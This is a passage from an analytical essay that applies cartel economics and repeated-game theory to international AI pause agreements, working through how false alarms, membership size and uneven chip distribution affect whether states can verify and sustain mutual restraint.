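One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when a set number of states have ratified it. If all ten states had to ratify, each would be choosing between 8.5 and nothing, and would sign. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would still get 7.5 each by going ahead, and the tenth knows this. Barrett counts only clauses that the other states would enforce, which brings the number of members back to two in this example. Since most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, he thinks the clauses mainly help states coordinate.

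Some treaties do contain a threat of this kind. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, covers the 1911 treaty that protected the North Pacific fur seal. Its four parties were the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada. If one of them broke the ban on hunting seals at sea and they could not agree on a remedy, any party could give notice to end the treaty nine months later. The study describes the treaty as a success, but the threat was not its only strength, because Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, also gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins. Agreements on locust control, including one with fourteen signatories, lapse if membership falls below three, which is a much weaker threat.

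Members can also penalise outsiders directly. In the example with ten states, a state that joins gives up 1.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it is worse off by 0.5 whether it is the third member or the tenth. Any penalty above 0.5 a year would bring in every outsider. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It bans trade in the harmful chemicals with non-members and has a fund to help poorer members with their costs.

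The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would use access to chips in a similar way. Access to advanced chips may provide even more leverage than access to ozone-depleting chemicals did, since so few companies can make the chips. But an embargo costs the sellers money, and it would have little effect on a state that made its own chips.

The Montreal Protocol was also an unusually easy case. FAO cites an American government estimate from 1988 that taking part would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion. In the terms used above, h was far greater than c for the United States, so it had no reason to cheat or stay out. A government would be in the same position if it thought its own AI projects were likely to kill its own citizens, but not if it thought the danger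 came mainly from other countries' projects.

### What happened to real cartels

There is only weak evidence that large cartels collapse sooner than small ones, as they should if the cartel thresholds describe the world well. Cartels lasted an average of about four to eight years in most of the samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, but many cartels either broke up within a year or lasted more than a decade.

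Studies disagree about how the number of members affects a cartel's lifespan. Richard Posner found in 1970 that 52 per cent of American cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. He had only 107 cases, so chance could easily account for the gap. Andrew Dick also found that larger cartels lasted longer, in a study of American export cartels, and his result was statistically significant. However, Levenstein and Suslow suspect that some of his longest-lived associations were not fixing prices. Another study found that larger cartels broke up sooner, but its result was not statistically significant.

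A cartel can also last for years without achieving much. An American beer cartel of the 1930s had more than 550 members and lasted nine years, but it had a price war every year.

Much of this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught, which may not be typical. A conspiracy of forty firms is probably easier to discover than one of three. Cartels that collapse within weeks may never attract attention, so if large cartels often fail early, those on record will seem more stable than large cartels usually are. A cartel's success can also affect its size, because high prices keep weak firms in business.

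Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion*, offer another explanation. A few similar firms can often keep prices high by watching each other, without illegal meetings, so the easiest cases of collusion never appear in court. In their model, illegal cartels are least likely in these markets. This would help to explain why the median cartel had between six and ten members in the American samples and five in a European one, when standard theory leads economists to expect three or four at most. It also fits the results from laboratory markets, where more than two firms rarely manage to collude without communicating.

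Garrod and Olczak also point out that detection cannot fully explain these surprising patterns, because legal cartels show some of them too. Legal cartels are also the better comparison for a treaty. Before the Second World War, firms from different countries could often form cartels openly. They could exchange information and fine each other, but no court would enforce their contracts. States that sign a treaty are in much the same position.

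Large cartels also tend to have support from a third party. The economist John Connor (2011) calculated that cartels with such support averaged 15.5 members, while those with no known support averaged 4.7. Levenstein and Suslow likewise found that industry associations nearly always ran the large cartels in unconcentrated industries. Large cartels that last may therefore do so because of this support, and without it, cartels of the same size might have collapsed quickly or never formed.

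A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. On average, they had 7.4 members, with a range from two to 35, and lasted 8.1 years. Having more than a critical number of members made no significant difference to how long they lasted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though that may be because only cartels already in trouble needed to retaliate.

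Only six cartels ended mainly because of cheating. In most of the other cases the authorities intervened, and several cartels lost their market to firms that had never joined. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and by mid-1994 the members had decided that their agreement was no longer worth keeping.

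## How do false alarms break a pact between two states?

Inspectors will miss some breaches and report others that never happened. Such a false alarm can end a pact that both states have kept. The states can't prevent this by agreeing to ignore doubtful alarms, because either could then cheat and dismiss the evidence as another false alarm.

### Price wars without cheating

Economists first analyzed this problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, started from Stigler's work on secret price-cutting and asked how a cartel could hold together if its members knew their evidence of cheating was poor.

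In their model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm chooses how much to produce in every period, and the others never see that figure. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on randomly varying demand. A low price may mean that a firm exceeded its quota, or only that demand fell.

The firms agree in advance on a trigger price and on how long a price war will last. Each firm produces its quota while the price stays above the trigger. If the price falls below it, every firm produces as much as it would under ordinary competition. This price war lasts for the agreed time, whatever the price does meanwhile. The firms then return to their quotas until the price next falls below the trigger.

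Suppose a firm in a cartel could earn an extra 2 this week by exceeding its quota, and a price war would cost it 40. The extra output lowers the price, which makes a war more likely. If the chance of war rises by at least five percentage points, the firm expects to lose at least as much as it gains, so it has no reason to cheat. The same is true of the other firms, so with a suitable trigger price nobody cheats. But demand still drops now and then and pushes the price below the trigger, so the cartel has repeated price wars even when every member complies.

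In Green and Porter's model, price wars help keep a cartel together. Economists had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was breaking down or that its members were fighting off a newcomer. A restraint agreement that its members suspended twice in thirty years and then resumed might also be working.

### Why the members can't overlook a false alarm

The firms in the model can work out that none of them had a reason to cheat. When the price falls, they know that weak demand caused it, so a price war looks like a pure waste of money.

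Green and Porter give two reasons why the firms fight a price war anyway. First, a firm that expects all the others to flood the market does best by competing too. Second, if the firms routinely overlooked low prices, extra output would carry no risk, so each firm would exceed its quota and the cartel would fail.

Two governments would face the same choice if a data centre used a tenth too much electricity. The United States might be nearly certain that China had complied. But if both knew that the United States would always ignore such a reading, China could safely divert a tenth of the site's electricity to forbidden training. Unlike the firms in the model, the governments could investigate first, as Baker and colleagues propose. An investigation would clear up many false alarms, but the evidence that remained must still have consequences.

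The first reason is the weak point because it only covers a firm that acts alone. The firms would all gain by calling off a war together, and so would two governments. Barrett worried that states would forgive a real offender to resume cooperation. They would be even more inclined to forgive when they believed that nobody had offended. A treaty could make suspension automatic, but the two governments could still waive it, and each would know that in advance.

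The model also assumes that the industry stays much the same over time, that the firms cannot single out one offender for punishment, that they all see the same price, and that the price is an imperfect guide to what each firm has done. Two states would meet the last three conditions if they shared an inspectorate's reports and their only response to a breach was to race. AI changes too quickly to meet the first condition well.

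The most profitable cartel of this kind sets its quotas slightly above the monopoly level. Members are less tempted to exceed looser quotas, so the cartel can manage with rarer or shorter price wars. Two states might likewise set a somewhat higher cap on training than they would want if they could monitor each other perfectly, in order to have fewer suspensions.

### The railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the theory using weekly data from 1880 to 1886 on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel that carried freight such as grain from Chicago to the east. If the railways had behaved the same way throughout, changes in cost and demand should account for all movements in price and quantity. Porter rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which the railways switched between colluding and competing.

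Green and Porter describe a hypothetical cartel in which a price war has a 2.5 per cent chance of being triggered each week and lasts ten weeks. The cartel would have a price war about once a year and spend a fifth of its time in one. They say these numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the railways.

Porter's test is good evidence that the price wars started and stopped, but weaker evidence of what caused them. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the same cartel, allowing for secret price cuts, and found "some support" for Green and Porter's predictions. *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) found that the cartel's cuts in its official rate depended partly on how many weeks remained until the Great Lakes opened to shipping. The railways could see that competition coming every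 year, so those cuts were not responses to a misleading signal. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railways also mattered.

The railway cartel's breakdowns may have had other causes. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, point out that Porter's analysis left out commodity market shocks and other carriers' rates. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railways, which had large debts, with a cartel of express delivery firms that were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns in the same period, and a modified version of the standard repeated game also implies that indebted firms find it harder to collude. But with only two cartels, almost any difference between them could explain why only the railways' cartel broke down.

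So the railways show that a cartel can stop and restart several times without dissolving, and honest mistakes probably caused some of the stops.

### Longer wars or harsher ones

Green and Porter assumed that a price war is ordinary competition for a fixed time. In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti looked for the best punishment in the same model, among arrangements that treat all firms alike. They found that the firms need only two levels of output, a low one for good times and a high one for price wars, and that the latest price is enough to determine which level comes next.

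The high output can exceed what firms would produce under ordinary competition, which makes the price war more painful while it lasts. The war has no fixed length. The firms return to their quotas once the price is low enough to suggest that they all flooded the market. If the price stays too high, some firm has probably avoided its share of the punishment, and the war continues.

In this model, no system of partial penalties does better than switching between the best regime and the worst. This seems to count against the graduated responses that Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings, though many of those responses are ways of getting better evidence, which the firms in the model cannot do.

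A safe equivalent of flooding the market is hard to find. Two states could punish each other more harshly than by racing, such as by sabotaging each other's data centres, but they would risk war. The calculations below therefore treat a return to racing as the harshest punishment available.

### What two states can withstand

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the beginning, mutual restraint is worth 1 a year to each state and racing is worth 0. Suppose that each year inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of flagging a complying state (a = 0.02) and a 50 per cent chance of flagging a cheating one (b = 0.5). Their errors about one state are independent of their errors about the other. Both governments see every report, and a single flag on either state ends the pact for good.

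If both states comply, the pact survives the year only if inspectors flag neither, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04 per cent. The yearly chance of an alarm when all comply, A, is therefore 3.96 per cent. If one state cheats, the pact survives with a probability of 0.5 × 0.98, or 49 per cent, so the chance of an alarm in this case, B, is 51 per cent.

Let V be the value of the pact to a state that complies. The state gets 1 this year, and with probability 1 − A it starts next year in the same position:

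V = 1 + δ(1 − A)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − A)).

With δ = 0.9, the pact's value V is 7.37. It would be 10 without false alarms, so false alarms reduce it by about a quarter even if neither state ever cheats.

A state that cheats for one year gains g and raises the chance of an alarm from A to B. An alarm costs it everything the pact would have brought from next year on, which is worth δV today. Complying therefore pays when

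g ≤ δ(B − A)/(1 − δ(1 − A)).

Because the state faces the same choice every year, this condition also rules out cheating for several years in a row. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3.12, so the pact holds as long as a year of cheating brings no more than 3.12 times the yearly gain from mutual restraint.

With perfect evidence the limit would be 9. Missing half of all breaches lowers it to 4.5, and the false alarms lower it further to 3.12. In the example g is only 1, well below this limit, so two states could keep the pact despite the missed breaches and false alarms.

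Neither state cheats, but a false alarm occurs in 3.96 per cent of years and ends the pact. The pact therefore lasts about 25 years on average, with an even chance of ending within about 17. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts for decades, but this pact has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving for 25 years.

More sensitive inspectors would not necessarily help. Suppose they lower their standard of proof and catch 80 per cent of cheats, but also flag 10 per cent of complying states each year. A rises to 19 per cent and B to 82 per cent. The limit on g falls to 2.09, and the pact lasts about five years on average. If they become very cautious instead, with a = 0.5 per cent and b = 30 per cent, the limit is 2.42 and the pact lasts about a century on average. Both limits are lower than 3.12, but for two states with a temptation of 1 the cautious inspectors are clearly the best of the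 three, because they deter cheating and hardly ever end the pact by mistake.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what a and b would be for an AI agreement. The false-alarm rate also has to count only the alarms that remain unexplained after investigation. Fifty unusual meter readings a year would do no harm if inspectors could explain all of them.

### How long to suspend the pact

Ending the pact forever is a drastic response to an alarm that is probably false. Suppose the two states instead suspend it for five years after each alarm and then resume it. The pact runs for 25 years on average before an alarm, so they spend five years out of every thirty racing, or about one sixth of the time. The shorter suspension deters cheating less, because a cheat loses five years of restraint instead of all of it, and the limit on g falls from 3.12 to 1.51.

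For a suspension of T years, the condition becomes

g ≤ (B − A)(δ − δ^(T+1))/(1 − δ(1 − A) − δ^(T+1)A).

The table uses the original inspectors, with a = 2 per cent and b = 50 per cent. The last column gives the pact's value to each state on the day it starts.

| Length of suspension | Largest g it deters | Share of time suspended | Value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.41 | 4% | 9.66 |
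| 3 years | 1.05 | 11% | 9.12 |
| 5 years | 1.51 | 17% | 8.73 |
| 10 years | 2.24 | 28% | 8.12 |
| For good | 3.12 | All time after the first alarm | 7.37 |

If both governments know that g is 1, they should choose three years, the shortest suspension that deters cheating. But a government can only guess how tempted its rival is, and the rival has a reason to understate its temptation. If g turned out to be 1.3, the three-year suspension would no longer deter cheating, but the five-year one would. This uncertainty is a reason to choose a longer suspension than seems necessary.

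The two states can reduce their losses from false alarms only so far by adjusting the punishment. To deter a cheat, an alarm must lower its payoff by at least g/(B − A), which is 2.13 when g is 1. Complying states suffer that loss by mistake in 3.96 per cent of years, so false alarms lower each state's payoff by at least 0.08 a year, about a twelfth of what the pact is worth. A shorter, harsher punishment causes just as much loss, because it must still be severe enough to deter. Only better evidence reduces the loss, unless the punishment falls mainly on the suspected state.

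Suspending a pact is also an option only if the states can later resume it. Railways could restore their old rates after a ten-week price war, but two states that had raced for five years might by then have built what the pact was meant to prevent. In that case, even a short suspension would end the pact permanently.

### A current model of an AI pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to pause frontier AI for three years. Either can secretly continue. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5. If one secretly continues and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0.

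Gan builds the illustrative payoffs from assumed values for surviving and for controlling the technology, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Both countries also pay for inspections, and each will refuse the agreement if inspections cost it more than it gains from pausing.

Discovering a breakout is useful only if inspectors do so early enough for the other country to restart its own programme before it loses its position. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0, instead of 3.2. If the chance of a timely discovery is q, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q. This is no more than the 2.5 from restraint once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

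That figure is surprisingly low, but it is only enough to make cheating unattractive. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that doubted whether its rival would weigh the odds this way would want much better inspections.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible in Gan's example, where a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. But the example assumes milder risks than the scenario used in the rest of Gan's paper, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race too, so no amount of inspection can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. A government that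 convinced everyone it would never race again would lack a credible threat from the first day.

Gan's main result is that a pause needs more inspection the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years it would need only 5.74. The same amount of inspection that gave a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery at the start would then give about 17 per cent. The two countries would have to pay for more and more inspection, and by month 19 it would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If each inspection cost half as much, they could continue until about month 32.

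AI differs most from Green and Porter's unchanging industry in this respect, and the difference makes the 25-year average look optimistic. In the condition for two states, b would have to mean the chance of flagging a cheat while the other side can still respond. That chance would fall every year as compute grows, so a cap on the number of chips would slow the decline.

The compute gap between the two countries also affects how much monitoring a pact needs. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China's share of the world's compute grew towards America's, a pact between them would need better monitoring to stay equally stable.

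### Models without false alarms

In Gan's game, monitoring can miss a breach but never produces a false alarm, so two countries that comply will complete their pause without interruption. Gan acknowledges that including false alarms would require a richer model and that they could make agreement harder.

RAND's two-player models leave out even more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Suppose developing this AI first is worth 10 and developing it second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Acceleration then brings an expected gain of 2. If the shared risk it creates lowers each country's expected payoff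 by less than 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if by more than 2, it is a Stag Hunt.

In the repeated version, the technology may arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is easier when its arrival seems unlikely, because the countries then have more future rounds to lose. The punishment is a trigger strategy in which both countries accelerate permanently as soon as either one does. They respond to actual acceleration, not to evidence of it, so the model has no missed breaches or false alarms. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment can work only if countries can detect cheating, and they leave incomplete information and games with more than two players to future work.

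*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also studies a contest between the United States and China. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. It then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the contest less stable. Finally, it adds cumulative risks of catastrophe, which could make cooperation possible. The paper's summary does not list error in the evidence among these additions.

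Even in a Stag Hunt, a convincing false alarm could start a race between two governments that both preferred restraint. They could ignore a report they thought was false because they would have no cheating to deter, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would have to respond even to such a report.

A rough way to add false alarms to Gan's game is to suppose that, when both countries comply, there is a 10 per cent chance that a false finding ends the pause and starts a race. Restraint is then worth 2.35 on average instead of 2.5. For cheating to be no more attractive than restraint, the chance that a finding ends the pause in time when one country cheats must rise from 32 to 39 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a false finding, it must rise to 45 per cent. If inspectors can raise that chance only by acting on weaker evidence, they will cause more false alarms, and the chance required to deter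 cheating will rise again.

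## What changes when many states share one signal?

Sometimes the members of a restraint agreement would see only a total, such as the number of AI chips missing worldwide. When there are many members, each one's cheating usually adds less to the total, so the total does less to deter it.

### Counting the world's missing chips

Suppose the members own ten million AI chips in equal shares, and a member that cheats can hide 2 per cent of its chips. Even when nobody cheats, the gap between shipments and declarations varies from year to year because of breakage, theft and clerical errors. Suppose the typical size of this variation, measured by its standard deviation, is 50,000 chips. With two members, a cheat hides 100,000 chips and widens the gap by two standard deviations. With ten, it hides 20,000 and widens the gap by 0.4 standard deviations. With n members, cheating widens the gap by 4/n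 standard deviations.

The members raise an alarm when the gap is at least about 87,500 chips wider than usual, and an alarm ends the pact for good. If the errors follow a bell curve, false alarms occur in 4 per cent of years, however many members there are. With the false-alarm rate A at 4 per cent and δ at 0.9, the formula used for two states gives the largest temptation that a group of any size can withstand.

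| Members | Chips a cheat hides | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm if one state cheats (B) | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 | 60% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 1 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 9% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.14 |

If g is 1, four states can keep the pact but five can't. The larger pact fails because a state that cheats barely raises the risk of an alarm. False alarms don't explain the failure, since twenty complying states would have one every 25 years on average, the same as two states would.

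The members could lower the threshold, but this helps little. For ten states, the most effective threshold deters a temptation of up to 0.43, and it produces a false alarm in about 14 per cent of years, so the pact would last only seven years on average. To do as well as two states, the ten would have to cut the error in the count to a fifth of its current size, or 10,000 chips.

These figures assume that a state with fewer chips hides fewer. If a forbidden project needs 100,000 chips whichever state runs it, cheating widens the gap by two standard deviations in a group of any size, and adding members does no harm. The true effect may lie between these two cases. Each new member might add its own bookkeeping errors, and if these are independent, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of members. Monitoring would then deter a breach of 100,000 chips if the temptation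 is at most 2.2 among four states, 1.0 among ten and 0.6 among twenty.

An unexplained jump in capability is a different kind of signal, because the best model in the world comes from one project. If a state cheated and released a surprisingly capable model, it would be as noticeable among twenty states as between two. But the state could keep the model secret, and a model that only matched the existing frontier would not stand out. When more members have capable laboratories, there are also more honest breakthroughs, so each surprise is weaker evidence that somebody cheated.

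### When one player stops mattering

The oldest theorems about cooperation as a group grows without limit, by Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990), concern anonymous groups, in which the signal depends on how many players take each action but not on who they are. The signal must also respond continuously, so that a small change in the share of players who cheat makes only a small change in the probability of each signal. If δ stays fixed while the group grows, play then becomes nearly myopic, meaning that the players do roughly what would be best for them if there were no next year. The worldwide chip count fits these conditions well, but a perfect alarm that sounds whenever anybody cheats does not, because a single cheat raises the probability of an alarm from zero to one.

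Observing each player separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player facing many small ones, without assuming that the small ones are anonymous. If the small players' actions are observed with noise, and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded, then as the number of small players grows, the possible outcomes approach those of a game in which each small player is negligible, though the large player still matters. An AI agreement has two large players and at most dozens of small ones, so the theorem suggests that each small state would matter less as membership grows, but it doesn't set a limit on membership.

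Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, come closer to a usable rule because they let group size, patience and the quality of information vary together. They begin with the perfect alarm, which can deter defection in a group of any size if each player's payoffs don't depend on the size of the group. They then let players defect by accident. Suppose each of a hundred players does so 5 per cent of the time. In any round, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that somebody else sets off the alarm, in which case one more defection changes nothing. Among states, such an accident might happen when a company trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge.

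To measure information, they use channel capacity, C, the most that a signal can reduce uncertainty about what the individual players did. A report that can only read "alarm" or "no alarm" carries at most one bit, however many states it covers. In any equilibrium, the average gain from cheating that players pass up can be no larger than

k × √(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n),

where k is a constant that depends on the amount of noise and the range of payoffs. If C stays the same while membership grows from two to twenty, this ceiling falls by a factor of about 3.2. To restore it, the members would need ten times as much information, or δ would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.99. The ceiling applies whether all the members see the signal or each sees a different part of it.

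C tends to stay fixed when the signal is a single total, such as a market price or the level of a shared fishery. It grows in step with n when there is a separate signal about each player, as in the ratings that eBay and Airbnb keep of their users. The information available per player then stays roughly constant, and group size is no longer an obstacle in itself. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales. It can search the sugar shacks of those who break its rules and impound their syrup.

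Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that random audits can sustain cooperation, even though they reveal what a few players did and nothing about the rest. Cooperation is possible if (1 − δ) × n × log n/C is small enough, so random audits need at most about log n times the information that the first theorem requires. An inspectorate too small to examine twenty states a year might therefore do better to examine a few thoroughly, chosen at random, than to refine its estimate of the world total.

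This works only if the members can punish the state that an audit exposes. If every punishment falls on the whole group, as a return to racing does, better information hardly helps. The required patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), then grows exponentially with the number of players, so doubling the group roughly squares it. This happens because a large group always contains some accidental defections. If the threshold for punishment is low, accidents trigger it all the time. If the threshold is so high that accidents almost never reach it, one deliberate defection almost never makes the difference either, so only an enormous punishment would deter anyone. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that his own failure would end the project, but that a thousand people cannot.

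Sugaya and Wolitzky's ceiling limits the average temptation across players, so a few players can be strongly tempted and still comply. In one of their examples, a seller chooses whether to supply good quality and many buyers choose whether to buy. Only the seller has a reason to cheat, so observing the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. If only the United States and China were seriously tempted to race, reliable evidence about those two could likewise sustain an agreement with any number of other members.

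### Why constant updates can make things worse

A shared signal that reflects only the players' combined actions can be inadequate even with two players. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied a two-firm cartel much like Green and Porter's. They proved that the cartel cannot raise profits above the competitive level if noisy information about the market arrives continuously, without sudden events; the firms can change their output almost at once; and the price depends only on their combined output.

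Reacting faster lets states punish a cheat sooner, but states that react every day also have to judge each other on a single day's evidence. Suppose that a year of cheating gains a state 1 and shifts the evidence by two standard deviations, and that a state loses 7 from each alarm. If the members judge the evidence once a year, they can deter cheating with a threshold so high that a false alarm happens about once in 900 years. If they judge each week separately, a week of cheating brings only 1/52 of the gain, but it shifts that week's evidence by just 0.28 standard deviations. To deter cheating, they then need a threshold that produces a false alarm about every nine years. If they judge each day separately, false alarms happen about every three years. A state would then lose more than 2 a year to false alarms, while the pact brings it only 1.

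The firms can't solve this problem by watching the price every day but judging the results only once a year. A firm that saw high prices in the spring would know that it could safely overproduce for the rest of the year. If it saw low prices, it would rely partly on its rival to raise them. Making one firm pay fines to the other also fails, because a low price looks the same whichever firm caused it. The firm that stood to receive the fine would therefore have a reason to overproduce.

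In their numerical example, each firm earns 0.111 by competing and would earn 0.125, or 12.5 per cent more, in a perfect cartel. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, no agreement earns each of them more than 0.113. They also earn less if they can change output only very rarely, because a firm that cheats then profits for a long time before the others can respond. A cartel therefore does best at an intermediate frequency.

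The producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, ran into this difficulty when they tried to keep to a target price. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Members now had a monthly report with separate figures for each company instead of a constantly changing price.

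The chip count could follow the same pattern. Inspectors might publish it twice a year, broken down by state, rather than as a running total that governments could watch daily. In Gan's model of an AI pause, however, two years into the pause the follower needs less than six months to catch up with the leader's frozen position, so a half-yearly report could arrive too late to be of use. The best interval would probably shorten as the pause went on, so each report would contain weaker evidence.

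Some evidence about AI arrives suddenly, as when an engineer defects with documents or a satellite photographs a hidden data centre. The impossibility result doesn't cover such events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to earlier work by Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce, in which some cooperation survives fast reactions if cheating makes sudden bad news more likely. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore be less exposed to this problem than one that relied on a fluctuating total.

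### Large states and small ones

The worked example gave every member the same number of chips, but AI chips are distributed very unevenly. If the United States has about 75 per cent of the chips, China has 15 per cent, and sixteen other members share the rest equally, the results are very different for the same number of members.

| | Chips hidden (2% of its own) | Chance of an alarm | Largest g it deters |
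|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150,000 | 89% | 5.7 |
| China | 30,000 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Each of the sixteen others | 1,250 | 4.2% | 0.01 |

The count is strong evidence about the United States, weak evidence about China and almost worthless for everybody else.

*Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) finds a similar pattern in cartels. It models firms of different sizes that see only their own prices and sales, while demand varies unpredictably. A firm that undercuts the others can sell no more than its capacity, so a small firm takes few customers from its rivals, and they may blame weak demand. Suppose two firms can together supply 100 units and demand never falls below 80. If each has a capacity of 50, a firm can always tell when its rival has undercut it, as long as demand never rises above 90. If the capacities are 80 and 20, the large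 firm can be sure only if demand never rises above 84.

In their model, a very large firm also makes a cartel harder to sustain, because it can still earn a good profit if the cartel breaks down and so is less deterred by that threat. When monitoring is perfect, the lowest δ at which the cartel holds equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 0.75 if one firm has three quarters. A country with 75 per cent of the world's AI compute may likewise have less to fear from a return to racing, though a government that thinks the race could kill its citizens would fear it anyway.

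A good reply to the worry about small states is that their hidden breaches may not matter much. Suppose that all states gain equally from the agreement, and that the temptation is proportional to the number of chips a state can hide, with 100,000 chips giving a g of 1. Then g is 1.5 for the United States, 0.3 for China and 0.0125 for each of the others. Each is below the limit of what the count deters, which for the small states is about 0.0145 before rounding. With ten equal members, a cheat would have a g of 0.2, and the count deters up to 0.3. A signal that weakens as members are added can still be adequate if each member's temptation shrinks at about the same rate.

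The reply fails if a small project could be decisive. If the 1,250 hidden chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in under three weeks, and train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about ten. Neither model would necessarily be dangerous. But if a new algorithm let a run of that size produce something far more capable, or if a state stole the weights of a frontier model and needed only to improve on them, the temptation to cheat could be as great for Malaysia as for China, and the count would do almost nothing to deter such projects.

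Reducing the number of members would not help in that case. The United States or China could hide 1,250 chips as easily as any small state could, and a count with an error of 50,000 would not reveal them. A pact between just those two countries would therefore also fail if it relied on the same count.

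## Do false alarms add up when each state is inspected?

A worldwide chip count works badly in a large agreement because one state's cheating is hard to distinguish from the combined errors in every state's count. Inspectors can avoid this problem by judging each state on its own evidence, such as the power readings from its data centres. Cheating is then as easy to detect among twenty states as between two. But inspectors who examine twenty states also have twenty chances a year to accuse one that has complied. If any accusation ends the agreement, it tends to end sooner with each new member.

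Take the same inspectors as in the pact between two states, who flag a complying state in 2 per cent of years (a) and a cheating one in 50 per cent (b). There are now n members, the errors about different states are independent, and a single flag on any member sends everybody back to racing for good. If all comply, the agreement survives the year only if inspectors flag none of the n members, which has a probability of (1 − a)^n. The yearly chance of a false alarm somewhere is therefore

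A = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

If one member cheats, the agreement survives only if inspectors miss the cheat and also flag none of the other n − 1 members. That has a probability of (1 − b)(1 − a)^(n−1), so cheating raises the chance of an alarm by

B − A = (b − a)(1 − a)^(n−1).

Putting both into the condition for two states, g ≤ δ(B − A)/(1 − δ(1 − A)), gives

g ≤ δ(b − a)(1 − a)^(n−1)/(1 − δ(1 − a)^n).

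With δ = 0.9, the results are:

| Members | Yearly chance of a false alarm | Expected life if all comply | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 25 years | 3.12 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 years | 1.36 |
| 20 | 33% | 3 years | 0.74 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 years | 0.24 |

If the temptation g is 1, at most fourteen states can keep the agreement. With ten states, all would comply, but a false alarm would still end the agreement after about five years on average. With twenty, the agreement would no longer deter cheating.

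Deterrence weakens as membership grows, for two reasons. With twenty members, there is a 32 per cent chance that a false alarm about another state will end the agreement this year whatever the cheat does, so the cheat's own risk of being caught matters a little less. The larger effect is that the agreement is worth less to a complying state, only 2.5 times its yearly gain with twenty members compared with 7.4 times with two. A government that expects restraint to collapse in three years anyway has little reason to pass up an advantage now.

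### Demanding stronger evidence

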